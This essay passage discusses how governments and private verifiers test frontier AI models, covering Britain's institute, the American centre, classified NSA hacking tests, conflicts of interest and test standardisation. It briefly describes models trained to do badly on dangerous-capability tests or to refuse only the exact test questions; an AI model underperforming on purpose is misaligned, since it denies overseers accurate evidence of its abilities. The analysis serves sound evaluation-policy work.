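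The main weakness in the case for private verifiers is that they don't have the missing tests either. A government can pay researchers to invent tests without letting developers choose who applies them. The government would also need a way to tell whether a verifier's test for nerve agents measured what an amateur could do. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't always work, but they think governments should act quickly to make them an option.

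### Britain's institute has experts but no powers

Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body inside a government department, has more than 100 technical staff, including some who held senior posts at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has attracted talented people despite paying less than private companies, and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

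The institute also publishes research, including a study comparing the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this estimate to judge how long they have to repair their defences before a restricted model's abilities become available to everyone. An auditor hired by one developer would have little reason to study the whole industry.

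HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute in October. Spread over five years, this would still add £24 million a year, more than twice the American centre's whole appropriation for 2026. Britain's experience suggests that a government can hire capable testers if it will pay for them.

However, the institute cannot make a developer hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished reviewing them. The institute had no legal means of insisting on access, which it regained after 17 days.

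The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law. The government has no statutory right to examine models and no power to stop a release, and nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. The committee also warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. A developer could therefore release a model that the institute had found dangerous.

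A new British law would help, but most leading developers are based in the United States or China. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers. A developer might then release the model in Britain later than elsewhere, and it could still cause harm across borders.

### America's centre is small and close to the White House

The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would make it permanent in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many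 technical experts it could hire.

If each employee cost $250,000 a year (an invented figure), $10 million would pay for 40 people with nothing left for computing. The $20 million in the bill would pay for 80, and Obernolte's $100 million for 400.

The centre has also become harder to judge from outside. In 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. By November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

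Its access to American models depends mostly on cooperation. A White House executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other selected partners receive them. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Yet officials ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 later that month, so they evidently had other ways to block a release.

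### Political pressure and secrecy

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

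A president could press the centre to clear a favoured company or find fault with one he disliked, although these reports do not show that anyone changed a finding for political reasons. If the centre publishes nothing, outsiders will struggle to notice such pressure. An auditor paid by a developer has a fairly predictable bias towards leniency, whereas a politically controlled tester could be lenient with one company and harsh with another.

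Some of the testing is deliberately secret. Under the executive order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs America's electronic spying and protects its most sensitive networks, uses a classified test to make the final decision on which models are capable enough at hacking to fall under the scheme. The White House finalised its framework for testing models in August but had not published it by early September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

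It makes sense to keep a hacking test secret, because criminals could learn from it and a developer could train a model to do badly on it deliberately. But secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The agencies are allowed to share their assessments with developers but do not have to. A developer that never saw its results would struggle to dispute them, just as Roman merchants struggled to dispute taxes before Nero had the terms published.

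The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already do secret work for the government, and their contracts restrict work for anyone else, so they would not rely on fees from developers. Agencies would still make the final decision. The centres might well catch a technical error, but they would be a weaker check on political pressure because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work.

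### When the government is also a customer

The Defense Department also buys AI from the companies whose models the NSA judges. Officials might clear a risky model because the armed forces want to use it. They might also threaten a supplier with a bad assessment to get a better price or looser conditions on the use of its models. The French Crown put similar pressure on the tax farmer Antoine Feydeau.

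Britain faces a milder version of this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in free use of their models to a new government laboratory that will work on detecting biological threats. The government is putting in £100 million. The laboratory is separate from the AI Security Institute, but ministers who wanted the laboratory to succeed would have a reason to avoid a quarrel with either company. If the companies withdrew the free use, the government would owe them nothing, but it might have to find the money elsewhere or cut back the work.

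A government could reduce these conflicts by separating its testers from the departments that buy AI, giving the testers their own budget, and requiring them to publish what they safely can. A private verifier would have no defence contracts to negotiate, but it would depend on fees from future audits.

### Dividing the work

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments should test the most sensitive matters themselves and leave much of the rest to private firms. In the nine auditing systems they studied, public bodies did more of the work when four conditions held:

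- a failure could badly hurt outsiders;
- the risks were poorly understood;
- checking a company's claims was expensive;
- the auditor had to see sensitive information.

In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors gather and judge the evidence on security, and a public body supervises the auditors. Radio devices are too numerous and varied for officials to examine them all, and a faulty one usually does much less harm than a faulty aircraft.

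Stein and colleagues distinguish AI tests by how much the tester can see. In a black-box test, the tester can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs, as an ordinary user does. A white-box test examines the model's internal workings, and a grey-box test falls in between. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved in grey-box and white-box tests for critical dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Private firms could run simpler black-box tests and audit a developer's management and security, under public supervision.

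Their first reason is that a test which finds a way to extract weapons instructions from a model also produces a guide to misusing it, so fewer people should see the results. Their second is that there are few frontier developers, so even a slow public body might keep up with the tests. They say audits of management and security, by contrast, resemble work that private firms already do in other industries.

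Security audits fit this division least well. An auditor who learns how a thief could steal a model holds information as dangerous as many test results. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that security audits are sensitive, but they give more weight to the experience of private firms. They also suggest that the public body could appoint private auditors from a pool, which would stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

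The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure how well they do it. That omission matters in aviation, where the American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Stein and colleagues suggest that an AI testing team might include senior staff from the developer, because officials may not know enough about the model. Those staff could explain how the model works, but if officials relied on them to judge it, the developer would in effect be judging its own model.

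Stein and colleagues roughly estimate, based on other industries, that the public body would need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union. Britain's institute is approaching that size, although it does research and has never had to inspect every developer. The American centre could not employ that many people on $20 million a year. Stein and colleagues recommend funding the work from both taxes and industry fees. If the fees were compulsory, developers would help pay for the testers without being able to dismiss them.

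### Who will write the standard tests?

Standard measures helped states collect taxes with their own officials, such as the English excise officers who measured vats of beer. AI testers share some tools but agree much less about what to measure and which results are dangerous.

The most widely shared tool is probably Inspect, free software that Britain's institute built for testing AI models. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, but they can still ask a model different questions.

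Public bodies have also begun to produce common test questions. In July 2026 America's National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a platform that will grade models in selected subjects on data that only the institute holds (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). That should make it hard for developers to train their models on the answers. In October a private company, Scale AI, published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks produced through a partnership with the American testing centre to help agencies assess models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But Scale also sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought almost half of it in 2025, so even a test made for the government can come from a firm with a stake in the results.

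Testers agree least about which scores are dangerous. The NSA's threshold for hacking is classified, and Illinois lets each developer set its own. Britain's institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Part of the institute's extra £120 million will pay for work on technical standards. Taxpayers are therefore funding several of the main efforts to standardise tests, though developers and non-profits also write many tests.

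Competing verifiers would have mixed reasons to contribute to shared tests. Suppose a test for biological weapons would cost $10 million to develop and save each of five verifiers $3 million. Together they would save $15 million, but none would pay for the test alone. They could split the cost at $2 million each, much as companies in other industries jointly fund common standards, but they might then choose a test that their customers could easily pass.

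A shared test would also make verifiers easier to replace. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect that Inspect would lower costs for new firms if it became an industry standard, which gives established firms a good reason not to pay for it. Competition might also weaken the government's incentive to standardise, as it does in Johnson and Koyama's model. Verifiers would still want some accepted minimum, because one that had missed a danger could defend itself by showing that it had run the standard test.

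AI tests also become less useful over time, unlike weights and measures. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them well, or to refuse those particular questions while answering similar ones, whereas a brewer could not reduce the volume of beer in his vat by knowing how the officer would measure it. A test can also become too easy as models improve. Governments may therefore do better to standardise the procedure than the questions, as school examination boards do when they set a new paper each year and mark it to a common scale. Evaluators could keep fresh questions secret until the test, record how they ran it and let a second team repeat it.

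This work would have to continue as long as models kept changing, and private verifiers could do part of it. A government could make them hand over their tests and detailed results as a condition of their licences. It could then compare the verifiers with one another. If it later decided to test models itself, it could start with their methods, much as the English Crown took over its tax farmers' customs organisation.
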